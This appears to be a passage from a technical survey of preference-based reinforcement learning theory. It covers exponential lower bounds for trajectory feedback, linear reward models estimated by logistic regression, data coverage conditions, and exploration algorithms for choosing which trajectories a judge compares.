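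Assuming a linear reward does not by itself make learning feasible, because a model with a separate reward for every state and action is already linear. If a state is a complete history of up to 20 binary actions, such a model has at least 2^20 features. The number of comparisons in the guarantee of Zhan and colleagues grows with the square of the number of features, so here it exceeds 10^12, far more than trying every trajectory would take. Text has even more possibilities, since a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10^47 ten-word sequences. A linear model of text makes learning feasible only if it describes each text with far fewer features, which requires a substantive assumption about what the judge values.

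### Outcomes that require every step to succeed

Even with one state per step, the 40 rewards are useful only if the judge's score is their sum. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) studies a score that multiplies them instead. Each step either succeeds or fails, and a trajectory succeeds only if every step does. Pass-or-fail grades for long tasks can have this form, since one wrong step can invalidate a proof.

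Their setting is offline, which means that the learner receives a fixed set of trajectories and cannot collect more. There is one state per step and there are two actions. A hidden string θ of H binary digits gives the right action for each step. The data come from choosing both actions with equal probability at every step, and each trajectory carries a label that is 1 if all its actions match θ and 0 otherwise. Ren and Xie prove that, for any learning method, some θ leads to an expected loss of at least

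¼ (1 − n · 2^(1−H))

after n trajectories, where the best policy has value 1. For H = 20, the loss is at least 1/8 as long as n is no more than 262,144. In general, the number of trajectories needed to get below 1/8 grows like 2^H.

The proof first turns a policy into a guess at θ by taking the policy's most likely action at each step. If this guess is wrong at any step, the policy takes the right action there with probability at most 1/2. The probability that it takes the right action at every step is then also at most 1/2, so its expected reward is at least 1/2 below the optimum. It is therefore enough to show that no method can reliably guess θ from the data.

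The labels for any two candidate strings differ only on the two trajectories that match one of them. A random trajectory is one of these with probability 2^(1−H), so the chance that n trajectories include either one is at most n · 2^(1−H). If neither appears, all the labels are 0 under both candidates, and the learner's probability of guessing wrong, averaged over the two candidates, is at least ½. For at least one candidate, the overall probability of a wrong guess is therefore at least ½ (1 − n · 2^(1−H)). Multiplying by the loss of 1/2 gives the bound.

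The theorem holds even though the data seem good by a common standard. At every step, half of the trajectories contain the right action, so the data include each state and action of the best policy at least half as often as the policy does, for every H. But only one in 2^H trajectories matches the best trajectory in full, and a partial match is never labeled 1.

The data lack information about individual steps. If they recorded which steps had succeeded, a single trajectory would be enough, because each failure would show that the other action was right. If the label's expected value were the number of successful steps, a number of trajectories polynomial in H would be enough, as Ren and Xie also prove. To measure how much information an outcome loses, they divide the squared difference between two candidate rewards, summed over the steps, by the squared difference between the outcomes these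 rewards predict, with both averaged over the data. For example, a string of 20 digits and its exact opposite disagree at every step, so the numerator is 20. When the outcome is the number of successes, the denominator is also 20 and the ratio is 1. When the outcome requires every step to succeed, the denominator is 2^(−19) and the ratio is about 10 million. Ren and Xie give a polynomial guarantee for nonlinear outcomes when the largest such ratio is moderate, planning does not lose too much information either, and some technical conditions hold.

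The lower bound is for labelled trajectories, but it also applies to preferences. Anyone with the exact labels of two trajectories can simulate a BTL judge's answer by flipping a suitably weighted coin, so n comparisons cannot be more informative than 2n labels. In practice, a human judge might give more informative answers by preferring a trajectory that nearly succeeds to one that does not come close. Her answers would then reflect a return closer to the number of successes, which has the same best trajectory and is much easier to learn.

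### When only per-step rewards reveal the answer

Ren and Xie's example changes the objective from a sum to a product. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, show that scalar trajectory feedback can be exponentially worse than a reward at each step even if the return is a sum over only two steps. Their online learner can choose its own trajectories and knows the transitions, which are deterministic.

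The agent starts in a fixed state and picks a vector a of length 1 from a finite list of vectors in d dimensions. The next state is that same vector, and the second action has no effect. The rewards depend on a hidden vector v from the list:

first reward = ⅓ [ReLU(⟨a, v⟩ − b) + ⟨a, v⟩ + 1]

second reward = ⅓ [1 − ⟨a, v⟩]

Here ⟨a, v⟩ is the inner product, which is 1 if a = v and smaller otherwise, and ReLU(x) is x for positive x and 0 for the rest. Both rewards are generalized linear functions, meaning that each applies a fixed, known function to an inner product with the unknown vector. In the return, the terms with ⟨a, v⟩ cancel and leave

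return = ⅔ + ⅓ ReLU(⟨a, v⟩ − b).

Chen and colleagues choose the list so that any two different vectors have an inner product of at most b, which makes the ReLU term zero unless a = v. For b = 2/3, three possible choices of a give these rewards:

| ⟨a, v⟩ | First reward | Second reward | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| 1 (a = v) | 0.78 | 0 | 0.78 |

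A learner that sees both rewards can use the second one alone. That reward measures, up to noise, how close a is to v, and estimating d coordinates from such measurements is a standard problem. The learner finds an ε-optimal policy in about d²/ε² episodes, up to logarithmic factors. A learner that sees only a noisy label whose mean is the return gets the same mean for every vector but one, so it faces the problem of the single good trajectory again. The list can contain about 1.5^(d/2) vectors, which is 640 million for d = 100. Chen and colleagues conclude that any method that returns a 0.1-optimal policy with probability at least 3/4 needs a number of episodes exponential in d. Their theorem is not stated for comparisons, but a BTL judge does not help here, because she picks each trajectory with probability 1/2 whenever both miss v.

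Each reward would be easy to learn if the learner saw it separately. As a function of ⟨a, v⟩, it has a slope between 1/3 and 2/3 in size, so even a small change in ⟨a, v⟩ produces a detectable change in the reward. The return, which is the sum of the rewards, has slope 0 almost everywhere. *Provable Model-based Nonlinear Bandit and Reinforcement Learning* (Dong, Yang and Ma, 2021) had already found that maximizing a single ReLU function of this kind can take exponentially many samples, while smooth generalized linear functions allow guarantees polynomial in the dimension. The eluder dimension is also exponential for even a single ReLU neuron, as *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) notes. Chen and colleagues' example adds that a function this hard to learn can be the sum of two that are easy to learn.

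This lower bound does not apply to exactly linear rewards, because a sum of linear functions is linear. Without the ReLU term, the return in the example would be 2/3 for every vector, and there would be nothing to learn. If the linear parts did not cancel, the return would change steadily with ⟨a, v⟩, and the returns of a few different vectors would indicate the direction of v. Avoiding the bound this way requires exact linearity. On the chosen list, the first reward is linear except for an extra 1/9 at a = v, and that 1/9 is the entire difference in return between the best policy and all the others.

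### Whether structural assumptions are necessary

Before introducing their linear model, Zhan and colleagues write that it is "necessary to make structural assumptions about the reward". The argument about the single good trajectory supports this claim when there are too many trajectories to try, because no method can then find a good one unless their returns are related. The vacuum robot's owner needs no such assumption, because the robot has only three possible runs and the owner can compare them all.

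The argument does not show that the connection has to be linear. Chen and colleagues prove a positive result for BTL preferences in which the per-step rewards may come from any class of functions, including neural networks. Their bound depends on the environment through its coverability. This is the largest ratio, at any step, between the probability that a policy under consideration reaches a state-action pair and the probability that a fixed distribution assigns to that pair, with the fixed distribution for each step chosen to make the largest ratio as small as possible. If the state is just the step number and there are two actions, the uniform distribution gives a coverability of 2. In the tree, each of the 2^20 final branches has a policy that reaches it with certainty, and no distribution can give all of them more than 2^(−20), so the coverability is 2^20.

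For returns between 0 and 1, a fixed noise level and a coverability of C, Chen and colleagues' algorithm needs on the order of C · H³ · log N / ε² comparisons, up to logarithmic factors. N is roughly the number of candidate functions for rewards and values, counting nearly equal ones once. The candidates must include the true functions and satisfy a condition called completeness, which means that one step of planning with any candidate gives a function the learner can also represent. The algorithm is mainly of theoretical interest because each round involves an optimization problem that, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, has no efficient general solution.

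The reward class still needs a limit, but on log N, and the environment must meet the remaining conditions. Four examples show that each condition has a separate role. In the last, a robot starts in one of a million rooms at random and turns left or right, and the better direction in one room gives no information about the better direction in any other.

| Problem | Return is a sum over the given states | Coverability | Log of the number of candidate rewards | Comparisons needed |
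|---|---|---|---|---|
| One good trajectory, state records the history | Yes | 1,048,576 | 14 | Hundreds of thousands or more |
| Every step must succeed, state is the step number | No | 2 | 14 | Hundreds of thousands or more |
| Each right action is worth 1, state is the step number | Yes | 2 | 14 | About 1,100 |
| A million unrelated rooms | Yes | 2 | 690,000 | On the order of a million |

The top three problems all have 2^20 candidate rewards, one for each string of 20 actions, yet only one is easy. A short list of candidates therefore doesn't make learning easy when most comparisons cannot tell them apart. In the example with the rooms, every comparison is informative, but only about the rooms it shows. Chen and colleagues' own lower bound fits the same pattern, since the number of vectors and the coverability are both exponential in d.

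Low coverability is not necessary for learning either. Suppose that in the tree, where the state records the whole history, the return is a linear function of five known features of the trajectory. The coverability is still 1,048,576, but five unknown numbers now determine every return. Repeated comparisons of a few well-chosen pairs are enough to estimate those numbers, and therefore the returns of all trajectories, including those the judge has never seen.

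## What does a linear reward model assume, and how does it make estimation possible?

A linear reward model describes each step of a trajectory by a short list of numbers, called features, and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of them. The learner can compute the features from a recording but does not know the weights. In the version of Zhan and colleagues, every step h has a known function φ_h that turns a state s and an action a into a vector of d features, and an unknown vector θ_h of d weights, such that

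r_h(s, a) = ⟨φ_h(s, a), θ_h⟩.

The assumption also bounds the lengths of these vectors: ‖φ_h(s, a)‖ ≤ R for every state and action, and ‖θ_h‖ ≤ B.

Suppose the vacuum robot's software counts the rooms cleaned and the bumps into furniture at each step. The owner's weights are θ = (1, −0.5), so each cleaned room adds 1 to the reward and each bump subtracts 0.5. A run with three cleaned rooms and two bumps has return 3 − 1 = 2.

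### Three ways to describe a whole trajectory

Zhan and colleagues allow the weights to differ from step to step. They place the feature vectors of all H steps end to end, and do the same with the weights:

φ(τ) = (φ₁(s₁, a₁), …, φ_H(s_H, a_H)) and θ = (θ₁, …, θ_H).

The vectors φ(τ) and θ each have Hd entries, and the return is r(τ) = ⟨φ(τ), θ⟩. The weights can differ between steps, so this version suits an owner who minds bumps more as the evening goes on. If the weights are the same at every step, we can add up the feature vectors of the steps. Then φ(τ) contains the total number of rooms and the total number of bumps, and only d weights are unknown.

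Pacchiano and colleagues instead assume a known function that maps each whole trajectory to a vector φ(τ), and a score that is linear in that vector. The other two versions are special cases, but this one also allows features that can't be written as a sum over steps. Suppose the robot chooses one room to clean at each of two steps, and the owner scores it by the number of different rooms it has cleaned. "Hall, then living room" and "living room, then hall" score 2 each, while cleaning the same room twice scores 1. As with the hot soup and the cold beer, no sum of one reward per step can reproduce these scores. The best second choice also depends on the first room, even if the robot's current state does not record it.

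| Version | Trajectory features | Unknown weights for d = 2, H = 20 | A preference it can represent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same weights at every step | Sum of the step features | 2 | A bump costs 0.5 |
| Separate weights for each step | Step features placed end to end | 40 | A bump costs more late in the evening |
| Features of the whole trajectory | Any known vector | One per feature | Cleaning the same room twice counts once |

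Zhan and colleagues give every state-action pair its own reward by using one-hot features, with a 1 for the current pair and 0 for all others. The original vacuum robot has five pairs: leaving for the hall, trying for the living room, running the brushes in the hall, running them in the living room, and running them on the rug. A hall run has the trajectory features (1, 0, 1, 0, 0) and a living-room run has (0, 1, 0, 1, 0).

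When an application has too many states for such a table, the features need another source. For a language model, they usually come from the pre-trained network with its last layer removed, as Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) note in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. Estimating θ then means training a new last layer. Developers may also train the earlier layers on the preference data, which changes the features, but Zhu and colleagues keep those layers fixed to simplify the analysis.

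### From answers to an estimate

For the i-th comparison, let xᵢ = φ(τ1) − φ(τ0) be the feature difference, and let yᵢ be 1 if the judge prefers τ1 and 0 if she prefers τ0. Under the BTL model, she prefers τ1 with probability σ(⟨θ, xᵢ⟩). The maximum-likelihood estimate from n comparisons minimizes the average loss

ℓ(θ) = −(1/n) Σᵢ [yᵢ log σ(⟨θ, xᵢ⟩) + (1 − yᵢ) log σ(−⟨θ, xᵢ⟩)].

This is ordinary logistic regression with the feature differences as inputs and no intercept. An intercept would represent a habit of preferring whichever recording comes first. The first and second derivatives of the loss are

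∇ℓ(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ (σ(⟨θ, xᵢ⟩) − yᵢ) xᵢ

∇²ℓ(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ σ′(⟨θ, xᵢ⟩) xᵢxᵢᵀ.

The second derivative of the loss, multiplied by n, is the information matrix. It measures how sharply the loss rises as θ moves away from its best value. It has no negative eigenvalues, so every local minimum of the loss is a global minimum. Each comparison contributes curvature only along its own xᵢ. A comparison with an obvious winner contributes little, because the size of the contribution depends on σ′, which is 0.25 when the two returns are equal, about 0.2 when they differ by 1, and less than 0.01 when they differ by 5. Since κ is the largest value of 1/σ′, every comparison contributes at least xᵢxᵢᵀ/κ.

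Leaving out the factors σ′ gives the data matrix

D = (1/n) Σᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ.

For any vector v, let ‖v‖_D = √(vᵀDv), which is the root mean square of ⟨v, xᵢ⟩ over the pairs that the judge compared. If v is the error θ̂ − θ of an estimate θ̂, then ⟨v, xᵢ⟩ is the error in the predicted return difference of the i-th pair, so ‖θ̂ − θ‖_D is the typical size of that error.

Zhu and colleagues bound this error with an argument that is simplest when D is invertible and the learner considers only parameter vectors that satisfy the norm bound.

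1. Between θ and θ̂, the loss curves upwards at least as fast as D/κ. It therefore lies above its tangent at θ, and by the time it reaches θ̂ the gap is at least ‖θ̂ − θ‖²_D / (2κ).
2. The loss at θ̂ is no higher than at θ, because θ̂ minimizes it. The gap can then be at most −⟨∇ℓ(θ), θ̂ − θ⟩, which by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality is at most ‖∇ℓ(θ)‖_{D⁻¹} · ‖θ̂ − θ‖_D.
3. Combining the two inequalities gives ‖θ̂ − θ‖_D ≤ 2κ‖∇ℓ(θ)‖_{D⁻¹}.
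4. At the true θ, the gradient is an average of independent errors with mean zero, since yᵢ equals σ(⟨θ, xᵢ⟩) on average. Each yᵢ has variance at most 1/4, and the sum of xᵢᵀD⁻¹xᵢ over all comparisons is exactly nd. The expected value of ‖∇ℓ(θ)‖²_{D⁻¹} is therefore at most d/(4n).

Together, these steps show that the expected squared error ‖θ̂ − θ‖²_D is at most κ²d/n. Zhu and colleagues prove a version that holds with probability at least 1 − δ, for any λ > 0 and some constant C:

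‖θ̂ − θ‖_{D+λI} ≤ C √(κ²(d + log(1/δ))/n + λB²).

Halving the error takes four times as many comparisons, and doubling the number of features takes about twice as many for the same error. The number of comparisons also grows with the square of κ, which can be very large when returns vary widely. It does not depend on the number of states, actions or trajectories. In the tree with a million trajectories and five known features, suppose all return differences are at most 1, so that κ is about 5.1. The bound κ²d/n then guarantees a typical error of 0.1 after about 13,000 comparisons. The blind search needs at least 262,144, and adding steps to the tree raises only the blind search's number.

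The bound is for the worst case, and the actual error is often smaller. For example, if the robot's owner compares 500 pairs that differ by one room and 500 that differ by one bump, the formula with κ = 5.1 gives an upper bound of 0.23 on the typical error. The usual large-sample calculation from the information matrix gives a typical error of 0.10.

Zhu and colleagues extend the bound to trajectories with the same weights at every step by using the summed features in D. Zhan and colleagues allow separate weights for each step, which gives Hd unknowns, so their bound has Hd in place of d. Both results treat the pairs as given. A learner that picks each new pair based on earlier answers needs a bound that holds in all rounds at once. Pacchiano and colleagues use such a bound, which has an extra logarithmic factor that grows with the number of rounds.

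### Which weights the data determine

The norm ‖θ̂ − θ‖_D measures errors only along the feature differences in the data, so it can be small even when θ̂ is far from θ. If the judge compares a pair often enough, the learner can invert σ to find ⟨θ, x⟩ for the pair's feature difference x. This also gives ⟨θ, x⟩ for every x in the span of the observed differences, which is the set of their weighted sums. Adding to θ a vector orthogonal to this span changes none of the judge's preference probabilities for the compared pairs, so even unlimited comparisons of those pairs cannot detect the change.

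The owner in the earlier example has θ = (1, −0.5). If one run has an extra room and the same number of bumps, the feature difference is (1, 0), and she prefers that run with probability σ(1) = 0.73. If it has an extra bump and the same number of rooms, the difference is (0, 1), and she prefers it with probability σ(−0.5) = 0.38. Applying the inverse of σ to these probabilities gives the weights 1 and −0.5, so these two kinds of comparison determine θ.

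Now suppose the robot cleans more only by driving faster, and in every recorded pair the run with an extra room also has an extra bump. All feature differences then lie along (1, 1), and the owner prefers the faster run with probability σ(0.5) = 0.62. This fixes the sum of the two weights at 0.5 but leaves their component along (1, −1) undetermined. The weights (1, −0.5), (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5) all fit equally well, although the last describes an owner who enjoys bumps and doesn't care about clean rooms.

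To choose a policy, the learner does not necessarily need all of θ. Let φ(π) be the average trajectory features under policy π. The difference in value between two policies is then

⟨φ(π₁) − φ(π₀), θ⟩.

The data determine this number if the expected feature difference lies in the span, even if they do not determine θ itself. Otherwise, θ can change in a way that alters the number without affecting any preference probability, and only prior knowledge, such as the norm bound, limits the change. The table shows two cases for the data along (1, 1).

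| Expected feature difference between two policies | Value difference for θ = (1, −0.5) | For (0.5, 0) | For (0, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2): two more rooms, two more bumps | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 3): one more room, three more bumps | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The comparison in the top row is settled. In the bottom row, the more careful policy scores higher under the true weights, but the reckless one scores higher under the other two.

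With one-hot features, the same condition explains why the original robot could learn what to do. Its three runs have only two independent feature differences, and potentials account for the other three directions of θ. The expected feature difference between trying for the living room and going to the hall is 0.6 times (living-room run minus hall run) plus 0.4 times (stuck run minus hall run). This lies in the span of the two feature differences, so its value is 0.2 whatever the potentials are.

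If each option has its own one-hot feature, the span condition can be checked on a graph with a point for each option and a line between any two that the judge has compared. If the lines connect all the points, the data determine every difference in return, including those between options that were never compared directly. Zhu and colleagues point out that with these features, D is the Laplacian of the graph, a standard matrix. It has an eigenvalue of 0 because adding the same constant to every weight changes no comparison. They remove this constant by requiring the weights to sum to zero. With features like rooms and bumps, there is no such constant to remove, and the requirement would exclude the weights (1, −0.5). The proof of their error bound does not use the requirement.

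The data must also cover the differences between feature vectors, not the vectors themselves. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, two actions have features (1, 1) and (1, 0). Their difference is (0, 1), so comparing them can never determine the first weight. That weight isn't needed to choose between the actions, because the first feature is the same for both. Requiring good data about each feature vector separately would wrongly imply that the choice cannot be made.

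### Directions with little data

Real data rarely miss a direction entirely, but they may contain very little information about it. Suppose that 980 out of 1,000 comparisons have difference (1, 1) and the remaining 20 have difference (1, 0). These differences span the plane, so unlimited data of this kind would determine both weights. After 1,000 comparisons, however, the standard errors calculated from the information matrix are still large.

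| Comparisons | Standard error of the room weight | Of the bump weight | Of the value difference for (2, 2) | For (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 along (1, 0), 500 along (0, 1) | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| 980 along (1, 1), 20 along (1, 0) | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.13 | 1.03 |

The lopsided data are better for the comparison along (2, 2) and nearly useless for (1, 3), where the true value difference is −0.5. In their analysis, Zhan and colleagues separate the two influences with the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. The error in the estimated value difference is at most

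‖φ(π₁) − φ(π₀)‖_{D⁻¹} · ‖θ̂ − θ‖_D.

The maximum-likelihood bound controls the right-hand factor. The left-hand factor measures how well the compared pairs cover this particular choice between policies. For (1, 3), it is 4.5 with the balanced data and 14.5 with the lopsided data.

When D is not invertible, the term with λ keeps the bound valid. Zhu and colleagues suggest λ = κ²(d + log(1/δ))/(B²n), which makes the two terms under the square root equal. In a direction without any data, the bound then limits the error only to a constant multiple of B, however large n becomes, which is no more than was known about that direction at the start.

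The reward parameters must be estimated from the features of the trajectories the judge compared, not from the policies' average features. Suppose one policy always has return 0, and another has return 10 with probability 0.2 and −1 otherwise. The second policy has the higher value, 1.2, but a BTL judge who sees one run of each prefers the second policy's run only 42% of the time. Pacchiano and colleagues define the preference between two policies as σ applied to the difference in their values, which gives 0.77 here. That definition is useful for measuring regret, but it doesn't give the frequency with which a judge comparing single runs prefers the second policy's run.

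### What each assumption supplies

Because the features are known, the learner can calculate xᵢ and tell which weights an answer will help determine before it asks the question. The matrix D therefore does not depend on the answers. If the features leave out something the owner cares about, no value of θ is correct and the error bound no longer applies.

Exact linearity lets the learner apply what it learns from one pair to another. For example, it can calculate the value of (1, 3) from the values of (1, 0) and (0, 1), without any comparisons involving (1, 3). Linearity also ensures that every local minimum of the loss is a global minimum. Zhu and colleagues also prove a bound for smooth nonlinear rewards, but it contains a term that depends on the curvature of the reward function and does not shrink as n grows. They leave open how to remove this term.

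Without the norm bounds, the estimate may not exist. If the owner compares ten pairs with difference (1, 0), there is a 4% chance that she picks the extra room every time. The likelihood then keeps rising as the first weight goes to infinity, so it has no maximum unless θ is bounded. Pacchiano and colleagues subtract a penalty proportional to ‖θ‖² from the log-likelihood, which makes the solution finite and unique, and then project it onto the allowed set if its norm is still too large. The norm bounds also limit the possible return differences and therefore κ.

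A learner that knows the link function σ, which turns return differences into probabilities, can convert preference frequencies back into return differences. Frequencies of 0.73 for an extra room and 0.38 for an extra bump then imply that one room makes up for exactly two bumps. The Thurstone–Mosteller model, which uses the normal distribution, would give a ratio of 1.97, so the choice between the two standard models hardly matters here. It matters more for lopsided comparisons, where the tails of the two functions differ.

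The formulas also assume that a single judge with fixed weights gives all the answers, and that her answers are independent. Suppose two people share the robot and answer equally often. One gives a clean room weight 2 and the other gives it weight 0. Their pooled answers favor a run with one extra clean room 69% of the time, which corresponds to a return difference of 0.80. With two extra clean rooms, the difference should double to 1.60, but the pooled answers favor that run only 74% of the time, which corresponds to 1.05. No single weight fits both frequencies, even though each person follows the linear model exactly.

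### Predicting answers and recovering weights

Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, study what happens when some of these assumptions are missing. Their setting has no states or policies, only options with m known features between 0 and 1. The unknown weights are at least 0 and sum to 1. A learner may try to predict which option is truly better in a new pair from the same source as the old ones, or to recover the weights themselves.

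Without noise, the judge's preferences are easy to predict. The judge prefers the second option when the feature difference x satisfies ⟨w, x⟩ > 0, so a plane through the origin, defined by the weights w, separates the differences by which option the judge prefers. Learning such a plane from examples is a classical problem, and (m + log(1/δ))/ε pairs are enough, up to logarithmic factors, to predict the preference correctly on all but a fraction ε of new pairs.

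It can be impossible to recover the weights from the same data. In Ge and colleagues' counterexample, the second option in every pair has a higher value for every feature. Since no weight is negative, every possible judge prefers the second option. The learner can therefore predict every answer correctly without training, but the answers contain no information about the weights.

Noise with a known distribution removes this difficulty. Suppose the two features are cleanliness and quiet, and the owner's weights are 0.7 and 0.3. One run beats another by 0.4 on cleanliness and 0.2 on quiet, so its return is higher by 0.34. A noiseless owner always picks the better run, but a BTL owner picks it 58.4% of the time, and the learner can recover 0.34 from this frequency. Because the weights sum to 1, they must be 0.7 and 0.3. Ge and colleagues stress how much this depends on the assumed noise model.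 They extend the error bound of Zhu and colleagues to other known noise distributions with enough curvature, and conclude that the weights are efficiently learnable if the smallest eigenvalue of D stays above a positive constant. That eigenvalue is 0.5 for the balanced data in the earlier table and 0.01 for the lopsided data.

Noise has the opposite effect on prediction. Ge and colleagues prove that with BTL noise and arbitrary pairs, no method can efficiently predict the truly better option in all cases. Their proof uses a source that keeps producing the same pair, whose returns are almost equal. If the returns differ by 0.01, the judge picks the better option 50.25% of the time, and identifying it with 95% confidence takes more than 100,000 comparisons. That number grows without limit as the returns get closer.

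This negative result does not contradict the maximum-likelihood bound, which holds for near-ties too. The bound concerns the size of a return difference, while the prediction task counts every wrong ordering as a full mistake. When the goal is a good policy, confusing two options whose returns differ by 0.01 lowers the return by only 0.01. Ge and colleagues also show that efficient prediction is possible when near-ties are rare. Their result requires pairs drawn from a sufficiently spread-out distribution and covers both BTL and Thurstone–Mosteller noise.

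A learner that can choose the pairs has a much better chance of recovering the weights. With two features and a noiseless judge, the learner can offer a choice between options with features (1 − c, 0) and (0, c). The judge prefers the first option exactly when its weight on the first feature, w₁, is greater than c. If the learner starts at c = 0.5 and halves the remaining interval after each answer, it finds w₁ to within 0.001 after ten questions. For m features, Ge and colleagues' version of this search needs on the order of m log(√m/ε) questions to reach an error of ε.

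With a noisy judge, the learner repeats each question and goes by the majority. If there is no clear majority, w₁ must be close to c, so the learner stops. The number of questions remains polynomial under the BTL model. However, a majority vote ignores how large the majority is. If the learner knows σ, it can do better by repeating one informative question, such as (1, 0) against (0, 1), and applying σ⁻¹ to the observed frequency of one answer. About 10,000 repetitions give w₁ with a standard error of 0.01, while a majority vote needs more than 100,000 to tell whether w₁ is above or below a value of c that is 0.01 away.

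This search assumes that the learner can construct an option with any features, which Ge and colleagues acknowledge may be hard in practice. A reinforcement learning agent can only show the judge trajectories that its environment allows, and it may first have to learn how to produce them. If rooms and bumps always increase together, the agent will never obtain a pair with difference (1, 0). But then every difference between policies also lies along (1, 1), so the missing weight doesn't matter. The ambiguity is harmful only if the agent could clean without bumping into things but has never done so.

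## Which trajectories should be compared when the learner can explore?

A learner that can act in its environment chooses which two trajectories the judge sees. *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Novoseller, Wei and colleagues, 2019) pointed out that the learner incurs regret on both trajectories but learns about the reward only from the difference between them, which makes the choice difficult. The vacuum robot, for which the hall has value 1 and trying for the living room has value 1.2, can choose the pair for a round in three ways.

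| Policies in the round | Regret | What the owner's answer can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Hall twice | 0.2 | Nothing, because the two runs are identical |
| Living room twice | 0 | In 48% of rounds, how a living-room run compares with a stuck run |
| One of each | 0.1 | How the hall compares with the living room or with a stuck run |

The robot learns about the hall only from the last kind of round, and each such round adds 0.1 to its regret. Under scalar trajectory feedback, even a round with two trips to the hall would give two noisy measurements of the hall's return. Novoseller and colleagues explain that regret proofs for scalar feedback rely on such measurements, so they do not carry over to comparisons.

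Their algorithm, Dueling Posterior Sampling, keeps one probability distribution over the transition probabilities and another over the rewards of all state-action pairs. In each round, it independently draws two full sets of transitions and rewards from these distributions and computes the best policy for each. The robot runs both policies, the owner compares the two runs, and the algorithm updates the distributions with her answer. While it is still uncertain whether the hall or the living room is better, the two draws often lead to different choices, so the owner compares the two rooms. Once there is enough data to tell which is better, both draws lead to the same policy and the regret stops growing.

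Novoseller and colleagues proved that the average regret of this method tends to zero, which they describe as the first regret guarantee for preference-based reinforcement learning. The guarantee covers only judges whose preference probability rises linearly with the return difference, not along the logistic curve. It also holds only in the limit of many rounds, and only on average over environments drawn from the prior.

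### Keeping every policy that might be best

Pacchiano and colleagues gave bounds that hold after any number of rounds. Suppose first that the learner knows the transition probabilities, so it can calculate the average trajectory features φ(π) of any policy. Suppose also that a robot has only three policies, whose average numbers of cleaned rooms and bumps are (0, 0) for parked, (1, 0) for careful and (3, 3) for fast. The owner's weights θ = (1, −0.5) give these policies values of 0, 1 and 1.5.

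The learner keeps a matrix Σ, which starts as λ times the identity matrix. After each round it adds xxᵀ, where x is the difference between the average features of the two policies it ran. This is the data matrix D without the division by n and with averages in place of the observed features. We can call

‖φ(π₁) − φ(π₂)‖_{Σ⁻¹}

the uncertainty of a pair of policies. It is large if earlier rounds contained little information about the direction in which the two policies differ. Each round then has three steps.

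1. Fit θ̂ to all the answers so far by maximum likelihood.
2. Set aside every policy that some other policy beats, under θ̂, by more than γ times the uncertainty of that pair.
3. From the policies that remain, run the two with the largest uncertainty and ask the judge to compare them.

The multiplier γ is large enough that, with high probability, the error in every pair's estimated value difference is at most γ times that estimate's uncertainty. When this holds, the learner never eliminates the best policy. In the example, the learner stops parking the robot once the answers show clearly that a clean room is worth something. After that, it compares only careful and fast driving.

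The third step bounds the regret of each round by the uncertainty that the round helps to remove. Let π be a policy that has not been eliminated, and let u be the uncertainty of the pair formed by π and the best policy. Under θ̂, the value of the best policy exceeds that of π by at most γu. This estimated gap has an error of at most γu, so the true gap is at most 2γu. Since neither policy has been eliminated and the learner runs the most uncertain remaining pair, u is at most the uncertainty of the pair it runs. The regret of a round is therefore at most 2γ times that pair's uncertainty.

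The total uncertainty is limited, because every comparison lowers the uncertainty of later comparisons in similar directions and there are only d independent directions. A standard lemma bounds the sum of the squared uncertainties over T rounds by about d log T. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the uncertainties themselves then add up to at most about √(dT). The multiplier γ is of order κ√d, so the regret is of order

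κ d √T,

up to logarithmic factors and the norm bounds. The number of states and actions does not appear. The horizon enters only through the bound on the length of the trajectory features.

The judge compares individual trajectories, but the learner chooses between policies by their averages, so the proof has to relate the two. Pacchiano and colleagues show that, with high probability, the matrix built from averages is at most twice the matrix built from the observed trajectories, plus a term of order d log T times the identity. This increases γ but does not change the rate.

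If the transition probabilities are unknown, the learner estimates them from counts of how often each action in each state led where. It adds a bonus to every state-action pair, which shrinks like one over the square root of the number of visits. The bonuses make it harder to rule out a policy that leads to unfamiliar states. They also enter the choice of the pair, so the robot goes to places it has rarely visited. The regret bound becomes

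κ d √T + H² √(|S||A|dT) + H^{3/2} |S| √(|A|dT),

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. The last two terms are the cost of learning how the environment works. Because the judge answers a question in every round, she has to keep answering while the robot learns about rugs and doorways, about which her answers say nothing.

For general function classes, *Human-in-the-loop* gives a regret bound that is polynomial in the eluder dimensions of the transition and preference classes and does not depend on the number of states. The main linear example is the linear mixture model, in which the transition probabilities are a weighted sum of known ones and the weights are unknown.

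These algorithms are statistically efficient, but they take too much computation to run on any but very small problems. With ten states, two actions and five steps, there are already 2^50, about 10^15, deterministic policies from which to pick a pair. Wu and Sun (2023), in *Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*, point out that dynamic programming, the usual way to avoid such a large search, does not apply here. Dynamic programming works backwards from the last step and finds the best action in each state separately. This is possible when the objective is a sum of rewards, but the uncertainty of a pair depends on features averaged over all possible trajectories, so the best action in one state can depend on what the policy does in states it can no longer reach.

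Finding the two policies that differ most along a fixed direction in feature space is easy, because it amounts to two ordinary planning problems. With two features, a learner could try a few dozen directions and come close to the most uncertain pair, but the number of directions needed grows exponentially with the number of features, d. If a trajectory's score is not a sum of per-step scores, even planning for a known reward can be hard.

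### Exploring first and asking afterwards

Zhan and colleagues separate the two kinds of learning with REGIME, an algorithm that finishes exploring before it asks the judge any questions.

1. Learn a model of the transition probabilities without using any reward. REGIME leaves this to an existing method for reward-free exploration. On average over the states that any policy visits, the model's probabilities must be within ε′ of the true ones.
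2. Set Σ to λ times the identity matrix.
3. Using the model, calculate the average features of the policies, find the pair with the largest uncertainty and add its xxᵀ to Σ. Repeat this N times. The agent does not move during this step, since the choice of the next pair depends only on Σ.
4. Run each of the N pairs once and record the trajectories.
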